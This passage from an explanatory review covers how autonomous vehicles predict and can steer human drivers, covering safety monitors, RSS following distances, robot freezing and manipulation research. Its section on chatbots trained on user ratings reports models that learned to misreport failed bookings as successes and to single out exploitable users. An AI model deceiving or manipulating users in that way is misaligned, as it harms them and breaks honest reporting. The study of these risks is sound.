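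The drone also underestimates the risk of a whole path, because it counts only the risk at the most dangerous moment. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each could have a total risk of up to 9% and still be accepted. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic but expect constant replanning to correct it.

They also let old observations fade, since a person's behaviour can change. At the junction, a car that never forgets would still turn after seeing the driver make 100 good choices and then go once. But if the car moves its probabilities 2% of the way back towards even odds after each observation, it will never turn, however many good choices the driver makes. An engineer has to choose a rate of forgetting between these two, and the right rate depends on how suddenly drivers change.

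Researchers are still working to make these calculations faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for the updates.

### Preparing for anything a driver could do

A worst-case planner doesn't need θ. It computes a *forward reachable set*, which contains every position another road user could physically reach by a given time, and plans a path that avoids all of them. Suppose another car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 2. It will be between 16 and 21 metres further on after one second, between 24 and 44 after two, and between 25 and 96 after four. The set soon covers most of the road ahead, even before allowing for steering.

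*Backward reachability* is usually less cautious because it allows for the planner's ability to brake or swerve later. It finds the unsafe set, which contains the combinations of positions and speeds from which the car could not be sure of avoiding a crash, whatever it did. Researchers calculate this set by treating the interaction as a zero-sum game in which the other driver is trying to cause a collision. This is a poor description of drivers, but a plan that is safe against deliberate collisions is also safe against mistakes. The car can follow any plan until it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, where a *safety monitor* takes over and steers it away.

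At the yellow light, a worst-case planner would wait as long as the oncoming driver could reach the junction in time to hit the car. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tries to reduce this caution by combining the worst-case calculation with an estimate of θ. Its monitor still uses the other driver's worst possible action, but chooses it only from actions that are likely enough according to a model of that driver.

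The model is a leader-follower game with noisy-rational choices. The monitor uses the driver's behavior to estimate θ and whether the driver is leading or giving way. If the driver clearly gives way, the monitor rules out actions such as speeding up to block the car, and the unsafe set shrinks. If the driver fits neither role, the estimate of θ falls, almost every action becomes plausible again, and the monitor returns to assuming the full worst case.

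Tian and colleagues tested this with three kinds of simulated driver. The table shows the average number of time steps for which the monitor took control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Motorway, full worst case | Motorway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
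| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive monitor intervened far less than one that always assumes the full worst case when its model predicted drivers well, and about as often when drivers were distracted. There were no collisions, but each figure comes from only 20 encounters, and 20 without a crash would be unsurprising even if the true crash rate were 10%.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. When the monitor treated its model as fully reliable, the collision rate with distracted drivers in the roundabout rose to 25, apparently a percentage. When it kept the estimate of θ but assumed that drivers ignore the car, it intervened for 24.7 time steps with drivers who did respond, slightly more than under the full worst case. A model that leaves out this response predicts poorly when a driver makes room for the car, so the monitor's confidence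 in it never rises.

Real drivers accept more risk than any of these monitors allows. In 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars, people entered the adaptive monitor's unsafe set less often than the full worst-case set, but they still entered it. Tian and colleagues found that even the least cautious set their method could produce was more conservative than the drivers.

The adaptive monitor gives up part of the worst-case guarantee. If a driver has behaved predictably for some time and then suddenly swerves, the swerve may be an action the monitor has just ruled out.

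### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car on a busy motorway can never be completely safe, because the vehicles around it could always drive into it. They therefore restrict in advance the worst case the car must plan for, based on what a driver may reasonably expect of others. The researchers work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and call their approach *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They want a car that never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes.

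"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a formal model partly because testing takes so long. The paper estimates that a car would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the software. The paper also argues against relying on simulation instead, because simulated people may not react realistically to new software.

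RSS has five rules, including not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The rule against hitting someone from behind leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap:

*d* = *v*r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*r + *aρ*)² / (2*b*r) − *v*f² / (2*b*f).

Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b*r or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *b*f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

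Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 or harder. The front car brakes at 8 at most. The rear car covers up to 10.25 metres before it brakes and another 55.1 metres while stopping. The front car moves 25 metres before it stops, so the gap has to be

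10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

This is about two seconds of driving. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 or harder, not 4 | 12.8 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10, not 8 | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes a full second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A gap can become too short through no fault of the rear car, for instance when another car cuts in. After its response time, the rear car must brake at *b*r or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't brake harder than *b*f or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer program called a theorem prover to check the proof for following another car, and carries the proof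 over to code that engineers can run in simulation.

The proof does not cover a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumes at most 8. A car 40.4 metres behind might then hit it, even though its software followed the rule.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

Assuming that others may brake harder makes the rule safer but the driving more defensive. At the extreme, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stopped, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these assumed values, because the values determine what one road user may expect of another. They also suggest different values for people and machines, and for wet or icy roads.

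IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake. Whoever applies the standard chooses the values, so two companies can both follow it and still keep very different following distances.

The United Nations rules on automated driving start from a general standard of performance. The draft that a working group approved in January 2026 required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for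 driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to have their safety management audited, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after they go on sale. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States support the rules. WAM reports that they take effect about a month after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

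A competent and careful driver presumably expects a lorry ahead to brake hard but not to reverse down a motorway. The phrase doesn't settle harder cases, such as whether that driver should expect an oncoming car to run a light that has just turned yellow. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on applying the standard that was still a draft that spring. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the assessment of a competent and careful driver is on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague in December. Until regulators agree on a method, manufacturers and the authorities that approve their cars will probably keep deciding much of what those cars should expect from other people.

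### When caution stops the car

A robot that avoids every place where a person might be can run out of places to go. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Suppose people in a hall can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction. After one second, each could be anywhere in a circle of about 3 square metres, and after two seconds, in a circle of nearly 13. If there is one person for every 4 square metres of floor, the combined area of the circles after two seconds is about three times the area of the hall. The robot finds no safe path, so it stops or moves back and forth without getting anywhere.

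*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly, unless it also models how people and robots make room for each other. If a line of people is walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap to aim for. Real people would move apart as the robot approached, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed won't plan for that. The monitor that assumed drivers would ignore the car had the same problem in the roundabout.

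Some robots try to avoid getting stuck. *Frozone* (2020) describes one that identifies pedestrians who are likely to block it and steers away from the area they are heading for. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. In denser crowds, a robot will almost inevitably freeze at times unless people cooperate. A car has less freedom than a robot in a hall because it usually can't leave its lane to go around a crowd.

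People may also learn to take advantage of a cautious car, as Adam Millard-Ball predicted. His *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) treats a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as players in a game of chicken. Each would like the other to give way, but both want to avoid a collision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −1,000. If one driver in 100 fails to stop, crossing has an expected reward of

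0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −9,

so the pedestrian waits. If the car always stops, crossing is worth +1 and the pedestrian goes. The small risk that a human driver is careless or aggressive protects that driver's right of way, and a perfectly cautious car loses this protection.

Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to cross in front of autonomous cars with impunity. He thought this could make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but could also slow the cars enough to put people off using them. The prediction depends on pedestrians trusting the car to see them. If that trust grows slowly, a model based on people's present behaviour might work well for years before more and more pedestrians start stepping out in front of the car.

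The worst-case methods plan for what a person could do in the next few seconds. They don't account for how a policy of always stopping changes what people choose to do over months. Confidence-aware prediction would at least detect that pedestrians no longer fit the old model, but it would then make the car more cautious, which would give them even more reason to cross.

### How far ahead to plan

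A car could also limit the effect of bad predictions by predicting less far ahead. If it misjudges another car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared, its estimate of that car's position is off by half a metre after one second and 12.5 metres after five. But a car that plans only one second ahead may pull into a gap that is about to close.

Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, study this trade-off mathematically for one autonomous car and one boundedly rational driver. The car plans *L* steps ahead using its predictions of the driver's actions, then adds a rough estimate of how valuable its position will be after that. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the car loses on average no more than

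*γ*^*L* *μ*v + Σ (*V*max + *lR*max) *γ*^*l* √*E*(*l*)

compared with the best possible driving, where the sum runs over each step *l* from 1 to *L*. The discount factor *γ* is below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. *R*max is the largest reward in one step, *V*max is the largest total, and *μ*v is the average error in the rough estimate. *E*(*l*) measures how far the prediction errors have built up by step *l*. If every prediction is wrong by the same amount *μ* in the same direction, √*E*(*l*) is *μ* × *l*(*l* + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

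Looking further ahead makes the term before the sum smaller, because the car relies less on its rough estimate, but adds more prediction error to the sum. With illustrative values of *γ* = 0.9, *R*max = 1, *V*max = 10, *μ*v = 5 and *μ* = 0.005, the limit on the loss changes like this:

| Steps planned ahead | From the rough estimate | From prediction errors | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
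| 1 | 4.5 | Under 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 10.3 |

The limit is lowest for a plan of three steps, or two if the prediction error doubles. Wang and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it too hard. The planner optimises against predicted people, who resemble real people less as the plan gets longer.

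However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the car's loss, and the real loss might keep falling as the car looks further ahead. In the last row, the limit is 10.3, which rules nothing out because the car can't lose more than 10. The theorem also assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve, whereas a driver at a yellow light either stops or goes.

In one of the paper's examples, halving the average prediction error from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the loss from 4,000 to 1,800. Wang and colleagues call this a 30% reduction, but it is 55%. In another example, halving the error in the rough estimate barely changes the result. They conclude that engineers should improve the predictions first, which seems sensible for their model but depends on the values they chose. They recommend finding the best planning length by trying different ones.

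### What each approach has to know

The approaches need different information and fail in different ways, which the left turn brings out.

| Approach | What it needs to know | At the yellow light | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with θ fixed at 3 | People's rewards and θ | Turns | Stays confident when a driver behaves unexpectedly |
| Confidence-aware prediction | Rewards, possible values of θ and enough observations of this driver | Waits until it has seen 22 good choices | Notices a change only after it has begun |
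| Full worst case | What a driver can physically do | Waits while the driver could still hit the car | Blocks traffic or freezes |
| RSS | What a driver may reasonably do | Probably waits until the driver gives way | Can crash if someone exceeds the assumed limits |

The entry for RSS is an inference from its rule that right of way is "given, not taken". Planning for the full worst case requires the least knowledge about people, but it is the least usable approach in heavy traffic. RSS uses a public rule instead of knowledge about the individual driver, and an investigator can check compliance with that rule after a crash. Confidence-aware prediction can adapt to the individual, but a car turning left may see an oncoming driver for only a few seconds, which leaves little time to adapt.

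Engineers can combine these methods, for instance by letting a planner use a detailed model of people while a simpler monitor checks each plan. This protects against a bad model only if the monitor doesn't rely on the same wrong assumption. In the simulations by Tian and colleagues, the planner always assumed that the other driver would give way. The monitor could correct this because it allowed for the driver leading or ignoring the car. But it assumed that the car's sensors always measured both vehicles accurately, so it would not have helped with a driver the sensors missed.

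## Can a model of human error be used to steer people?

A planner that can predict how a driver will react to each possible manoeuvre can also search for a manoeuvre that produces the reaction its designers want. The designers only have to change the planner's objective and can keep the same model of people.

### The same model with another objective

With a noisy-rational model of people, the car picks the action *a*R that maximises

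Σ *P*(*a*H | *x*, *a*R) × *R*R(*x*, *a*R, *a*H).

The sum covers everything the person might do in situation *x*, *P* is the human response model, and *R*R is the car's own reward. If *R*R includes a large penalty for collisions, the planner looks for actions that keep people out of danger. If it includes a bonus for every driver who slows down, the planner uses the same *P* to find actions that slow drivers down.

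Suppose that the car waiting to turn left can creep forward while the oncoming driver is deciding. This leaves less room to pass, so going is now worth −4 to the driver instead of −3. Suppose also that the car can hold back until it sees the driver stop, and then turn for its usual +1. At θ = 1, the model gives these results:

| | Car stays still | Car creeps forward |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the driver goes | 0.119 | 0.047 |
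| Car's expected reward for turning at once | −11.0 | −3.8 |
| Car's expected reward for turning only if the driver stops | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Creeping more than halves the chance that the driver goes, to 4.7%, but that is still far above the threshold of 1 in 101 (about 1%), so the car shouldn't turn at once. Turning at once would be worthwhile only if creeping lowered the driver's reward for going to below about −5.6. The car still gains from creeping, because more drivers stop and let it through.

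The drivers who go regardless bear the added risk. Out of 1,000 drivers, 47 still go, and each is worse off by 1. Another 72 who would otherwise have gone now stop, and each is better off by 2 if the model represents their rewards correctly. On those figures, drivers as a group are slightly better off.

A driver with a lorry close behind is worse off by 0.73 on average if the car creeps. Stopping is worth −4 to that driver, who goes 73% of the time if the car stays still and 50% if it creeps. Creeping gains the car 0.23 with this driver and 0.07 with the others, so a planner that counts only its own reward will creep in both cases. A planner that gives the driver's reward more than about a third of the weight of its own would stay still for the driver with the lorry behind, provided it knew about the lorry.

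*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) reports an experiment that varied this kind of weight. On a simulated two-lane highway, an autonomous car and a human driver had to merge into each other's lanes, and 21 people drove against the car at six settings of a "selfishness factor". Both cars merged faster when the setting balanced their rewards. Making the autonomous car less selfish therefore did not slow its merge, although cooperation is unusually useful when each car needs the other's lane.

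### Cars that plan their effect on drivers

The best-known work on this kind of planning is *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016). They built a model of a driver using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers people's rewards from their behaviour. Their planner then chose the car's actions by predicting how this driver would respond. It merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation, and nobody had programmed them. In a user study, real people appeared to respond as the planner predicted.

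According to a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues use the noisy-rational formula to learn the driver's rewards, but their planner assumes the driver makes approximately the best response. So steering does not require a model of human error. Even a perfectly rational driver will brake to avoid a crash when a car merges too close.

A model of human error could also let a system get a larger response from people than the situation warrants. Under Tversky and Kahneman's prospect-theory estimates, people weigh a 5% chance of a loss as if it were about 11%. If a car had a 5% chance of pulling out in front of such a driver, it would deter the driver more than twice as much as the risk justified. Sadigh's cars did not do this.

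An autonomous car can also probe drivers to learn about them. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go through. The car uses the other driver's reaction to estimate characteristics such as driving style or attention, and this worked significantly better than watching passively. The planner's reward includes a term for how much each action reduces the car's uncertainty about the driver.

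That term can lead a planner to make people's decisions harder. Suppose again that the car assigns equal probability to θ = 1 and θ = 3 for an oncoming driver. If stopping is better by 2, the driver makes the worse choice about 6% of the time. If the car's behaviour narrows the difference to 1, the error rate rises to 16%, and a single choice gives the car about a third more information about θ. A planner that gives enough weight to information would narrow the difference despite the extra mistakes.

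*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) combines probing with steering in simulation. A passive car learns little about a driver stuck behind it, because it assumes the driver wants to go only as fast as the car is going. The active car first probes to find out how fast the driver wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, the car approaches the widest gap in the next lane and brakes to block the driver, who then changes lanes. The paper presents this as helping a fast driver to merge. It may help, but the driver has no say and has to react to a car that brakes on purpose.

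Planners like these can steer people only as well as their models predict them. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt a driver model from an existing planner of this type and compared it with recordings of natural driving. The model's detailed control of the car did not match what people did. They also note that researchers rarely check these models against real driving, so a planner that seems to influence drivers in a simple simulator may have much less effect on a road.

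### Influence that wears off

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the same person meets such a car repeatedly. The paper defines a robot's behaviour as influential if it raises the robot's own expected reward and changes what the person does, whether or not the person benefits.

They used the same kind of planner as Sadigh and rewarded the car for slowing people down. Each participant encountered the car 36 times, split equally among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, after practising without the autonomous car until they reliably got expert-level scores.

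The influence faded with repeated encounters. By the last one, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The ten drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings, and some had learned to anticipate the car and avoid it. The drivers had practised beforehand, so better driving alone probably doesn't explain the change.

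These participants had reason to resist because they earned points for making progress, while the car was rewarded for preventing it. People might keep responding to a car that steered them towards something they wanted. The car's objective was also crude. Sagheb and colleagues motivate it with the example of keeping a driver to a safe speed, but the reward kept rising as the driver slowed, however slowly they were already going. A collision lowered the car's reward by 10 and the person's by 100, although both rewards weighted a unit of speed equally, so the car's reward put less relative weight on avoiding a collision.

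Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the planner failed because it was designed as if people always respond in the same way. Their replacement continually estimates the person's strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving, and how that strategy changes in response to the robot. It can then choose actions partly for their effect on later encounters. They tested the approach with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, it maintained its influence better than existing methods.

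People learn to see through simple tricks, according to the first study, which is reassuring. The second study is less reassuring because it shows that a planner can account for that learning too.

### An adversary trained on human choices

Sadigh's planner needed a theory of what drivers want. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead used a neural network that predicts a person's next choice from their choices and results so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to push those choices towards a target.

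The adversarial program succeeded in steering people in all three laboratory tasks where it was tested. In one, people chose repeatedly between options, and the program set the rewards before each choice. Another tested whether people could hold back a response, and the third involved a social decision.

An adversary of this kind can use the way a person learns to steer them toward a target option, without making that option better, threatening them, or lying. Suppose it must give two options the same number of rewards. It could place the target option's rewards where the person is likely to collect them and the other option's where the person is likely to miss them. The person would then learn to prefer the target option.

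The adversary in the experiments controlled the rewards, observed every choice and had many rounds to influence later choices, conditions that few cars have. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the method could also help people detect and avoid flawed choices. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where two of them worked, likewise presented the findings as a reason to learn about both the risks and the benefits of such technology.

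The idea has since spread to systems in which a person and a machine decide together. *Position* (2025) argues that nobody can judge how robust such a system is without considering the person in it, and describes a new attack that depends on timing. Its case study covers people who act in sequence, where an attacker might gain by choosing when to interfere as well as how. The paper mainly argues for changing how researchers test these systems, so it includes little about how often such attacks would work outside a study.

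### Steering a cook towards tomatoes

Dezfouli's adversary worked against the person. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023), the program and the person share a score, and the program tries to improve it by changing what the person does.

The researchers used *Overcooked*, the cooking game in which Carroll and colleagues tested programs with human partners. Their method, *offline reinforcement learning*, trains a program on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it practise on anyone. For the first experiment they recorded 25 games between pairs of people, 20 with the normal rules and five in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. They then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only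 tomatoes.

The program learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner and walk off to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose. The program had combined two things people did separately: abandoning a plate on a counter and picking up a nearby one.

In a second experiment, the program also estimated its partner's current strategy. When a partner headed for the onions, even though tomato soup was worth twice as much as onion soup, the program blocked the partner's path. It resumed its own tasks once the partner turned towards the tomatoes.

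Ten people played with the programs, for 30 games per kitchen and method. In both experiments, Hong's approach scored higher than the alternatives, including programs that imitated people. When the programs from the second experiment played with a scripted cook that always fetched onions, they all scored about the same. This is good evidence that the advantage came from changing the partner's behaviour.

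A second piece of evidence is that scores were much higher in the last 100 time steps of a game than in the first 100. This evidence is weaker, because the pots start empty and nobody can serve a soup until it has cooked.

Calling the partner's behaviour an error also puts too much of the blame on the partner. Someone who cooks onion soup is playing well under the normal rules, and the program could not mention the bonus. A person in its place could have said that tomatoes were worth double. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword", since a program with the wrong objective will steer people just as effectively towards a worse result.

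The recordings also contained no successful steering for the program to copy. An engineer who checked the training data for manipulation and found none would be wrong to conclude that the finished program couldn't manipulate anyone.

### Training on a thumbs up

The most worrying example involves language models and requires neither an adversary nor an explicit model of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models.

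The chatbots began as models with ordinary safety training. Williams and colleagues trained them further in four situations, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage people who wanted to do something self-destructive. A travel-booking chatbot learned to claim success when the booking had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. The others learned to play down the drawbacks of a harmful choice and to agree with extreme political views.

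The researchers then made only some of the therapist's users *gameable*, meaning that they would reward harmful answers. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. If, for example, a harmful answer gains 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 from any other, giving it to everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving it only to gameable users raises it by 0.02. Training therefore favours the second policy as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart.

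Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the therapist chatbot's harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful chatbots, and they showed none in the therapist chatbot when 2% of its users were gameable.

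The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback is unrealistic, and they did not test the chatbots on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which models trained on human ratings misled real evaluators. The chatbots were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The result shows that steering can develop even when the designers only wanted satisfied users, but not how often commercial systems behave this way.

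### From passing cars to fleets and ride prices

An autonomous car has few ways to steer a stranger it passes, because it encounters them for only a few seconds, has no information about their past and cannot talk to them. It can still use responses that nearly everyone shares, such as braking to avoid a crash, but the person may be injured if it misjudges one. Systems that interact with the same person repeatedly can learn more about them and steer a wider range of their decisions.

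| System | Contact | What its operator could learn | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single passing car | Seconds | How this driver is moving | Whether the driver yields, slows or changes lanes |
| A fleet | Thousands of short encounters | How local drivers respond on average, and how they adapt | Who usually goes first |
| An in-car assistant | Hours with the same person | Habits, preferences and reactions to advice | Routes, stops and purchases |
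| Ride pricing | Every booking | What a rider will pay to save time | Which ride the rider takes, and when |

A fleet could learn how to influence drivers without recognising any of them. Its engineers might want to test whether the share of drivers who go falls from 11.9% to 4.7% when the car creeps forward. About 230 encounters with a still car and 230 with a creeping one would give them an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One car might need months to collect that many left turns at a yellow light, but a large fleet could do it quickly and then update every vehicle. Drivers would adapt too, and experiments by Sagheb and colleagues suggest that they might begin to do so after a dozen encounters.

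Fleets of autonomous cars could also influence drivers without interacting with them directly. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes research on routing autonomous cars so that human drivers, who look for the quickest route, spread out and congestion falls. In simulations, the average delay was four times as long in the worst arrangement of selfish drivers as in the best arrangement with cooperative autonomous cars.

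Sadigh's group also designed a pricing scheme for a ride service. It learns how riders trade money against time, then sets the price of each route to reduce delays for everyone. The same model could be used to maximize revenue instead. Suppose the faster route saves riders ten minutes, which they value at $5, and that θ = 1 with rewards in dollars. To send half of these riders along the slower route, the service adds $5 to the price of the faster one. To earn as much as possible from the surcharge, it adds about $3.90, and roughly three-quarters of the riders take the faster route. If the service learns that a particular rider values those ten minutes at $10, the most profitable surcharge for that rider rises to about $8.

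None of that relies on human error, since the rider gets something worth more than the price. The service could go further by using riders' errors, for instance by charging more to those who habitually overestimate how long the slower route takes.

In-car assistants are closest to the systems that Williams and colleagues studied. An assistant trained on passengers' ratings would have the same incentive to give bad advice to those who reward it, and it would have far longer to identify them than a chatbot that exchanges one or two messages. But this is an inference, because the study used simulated conversations and did not involve car passengers.

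The experiments took place in simulators, games and laboratory tasks, and none showed a deployed driving system exploiting human bias, so whether one exists is still an open question. Sadigh writes that the industry usually overlooks its cars' influence on people and treats people like moving obstacles, which would make deliberate steering unlikely. But Waymo now tests its cars among simulated road users who react to them. Companies don't generally publish their planners' objectives, and people can't work them out by watching the cars. A car creeping forward to make a driver stop looks the same from the pavement as one creeping forward to see round a parked van.

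### Protection from the same model

People who build better models of human error can reply that autonomous cars influence other drivers whether or not anyone plans for it. A planner that doesn't model people's reactions will still cause them, but it can't avoid the harmful ones. A planner that expects the driver behind to react late can brake earlier and more gently.

Exploiting error can also be legitimate, as in the US Coast Guard's patrols against attackers. An engineer can use a response model to check whether a planner is steering people. Running the left turn with and without the creeping shows that the driver with a lorry behind loses 0.73, a loss that usually wouldn't appear in a record of collisions. The check works only if the engineer has the driver's rewards roughly right, and those can't be established from behaviour alone.

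Withholding models of human error from cars would not stop them from steering people. Sadigh's planner assumed that drivers respond almost optimally, and the chatbots in the study by Williams and colleagues started with no model of their users. A car without a model of error could still push in front of a driver and rely on the driver to brake, but it would be worse at predicting which drivers will brake too late.

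## Where does acceptable influence end, and what enforces the limit?

An autonomous car influences other drivers through everything they can see it do, even when it stands still, so it could not drive at all if it were banned from influencing people.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that treating all intentional influence as manipulation is too broad. Software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises is meant to change what the student believes, and would be useless if it didn't. Any workable limit has to depend on how a machine influences people, or on what the influence does to them.

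### Four cases

A car waiting to turn left may creep forward to show that it is about to turn. It may also bluff by lurching forward as if it won't give way, although it plans to brake if the other driver keeps coming.

A ride service may time a fare offer to exploit *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose its app predicts that a rider is about to check a rival service, and immediately offers a ride for $16 with a warning that the price will rise to $20 in one minute. There is an even chance that the rival charges $10. Otherwise, the rider comes back and pays $20. Checking would save $1 on average, because the average price would be $15. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains, so a $4 loss feels about as bad as a $9 gain feels good. That outweighs the possible $6 saving, so the rider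 takes the offer.

A car may slow down to calm a driver who is following too closely. If it eases from 30 to 25 mph over 20 seconds, the driver behind may not notice. With 8 metres between the cars, the time gap grows from 0.60 to 0.72 seconds, and the following car carries about 30% less energy into any crash. The driver behind loses 12 seconds every half mile.

### Influence that people can't see

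*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion gives people reasons, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but both happen in the open.

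Under this account, creeping forward is not manipulation. It puts some pressure on the oncoming driver, but the driver can see the car move and work out why.

The bluff is manipulation, because Susser and colleagues count deception as a form of hidden influence. The driver notices the pressure but doesn't know the car would give way, and so makes a sensible decision based on a false belief. A car that wouldn't give way would be coercing the driver instead. Coercion is more dangerous than bluffing here, so a rule against manipulation can't be the only limit on how a car treats people.

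The fare offer fits the definition best, since it uses a known bias at a moment chosen for reasons the rider can't see. The slow-down is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. They add that a greater benefit can still justify a manipulative act. Slowing too gradually for a driver to notice seems similar, although it relies on a limit of perception rather than a bias in judgement.

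Susser and colleagues think manipulation most deeply harms a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence that a particular technique reduces autonomy. The slow-down supports this reply, since losing 12 seconds hardly reduces a tailgater's control over their life.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

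Micah Carroll, who also led the *Overcooked* experiment, and his colleagues do not settle on one definition. They identify four features that a definition might require:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it is planning how the influence will serve its objective. This requires no consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers.
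- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the action.

The table applies both accounts to the four cases, assuming that the planner or app chose each action for its predicted effect.

| Case | Hidden influence? | Incentive and intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
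| Creeping forward | No | Yes | Low | Depends on the driver |
| Bluffing | Yes, through deception | Yes | Partial | Delay and a risk of a crash |
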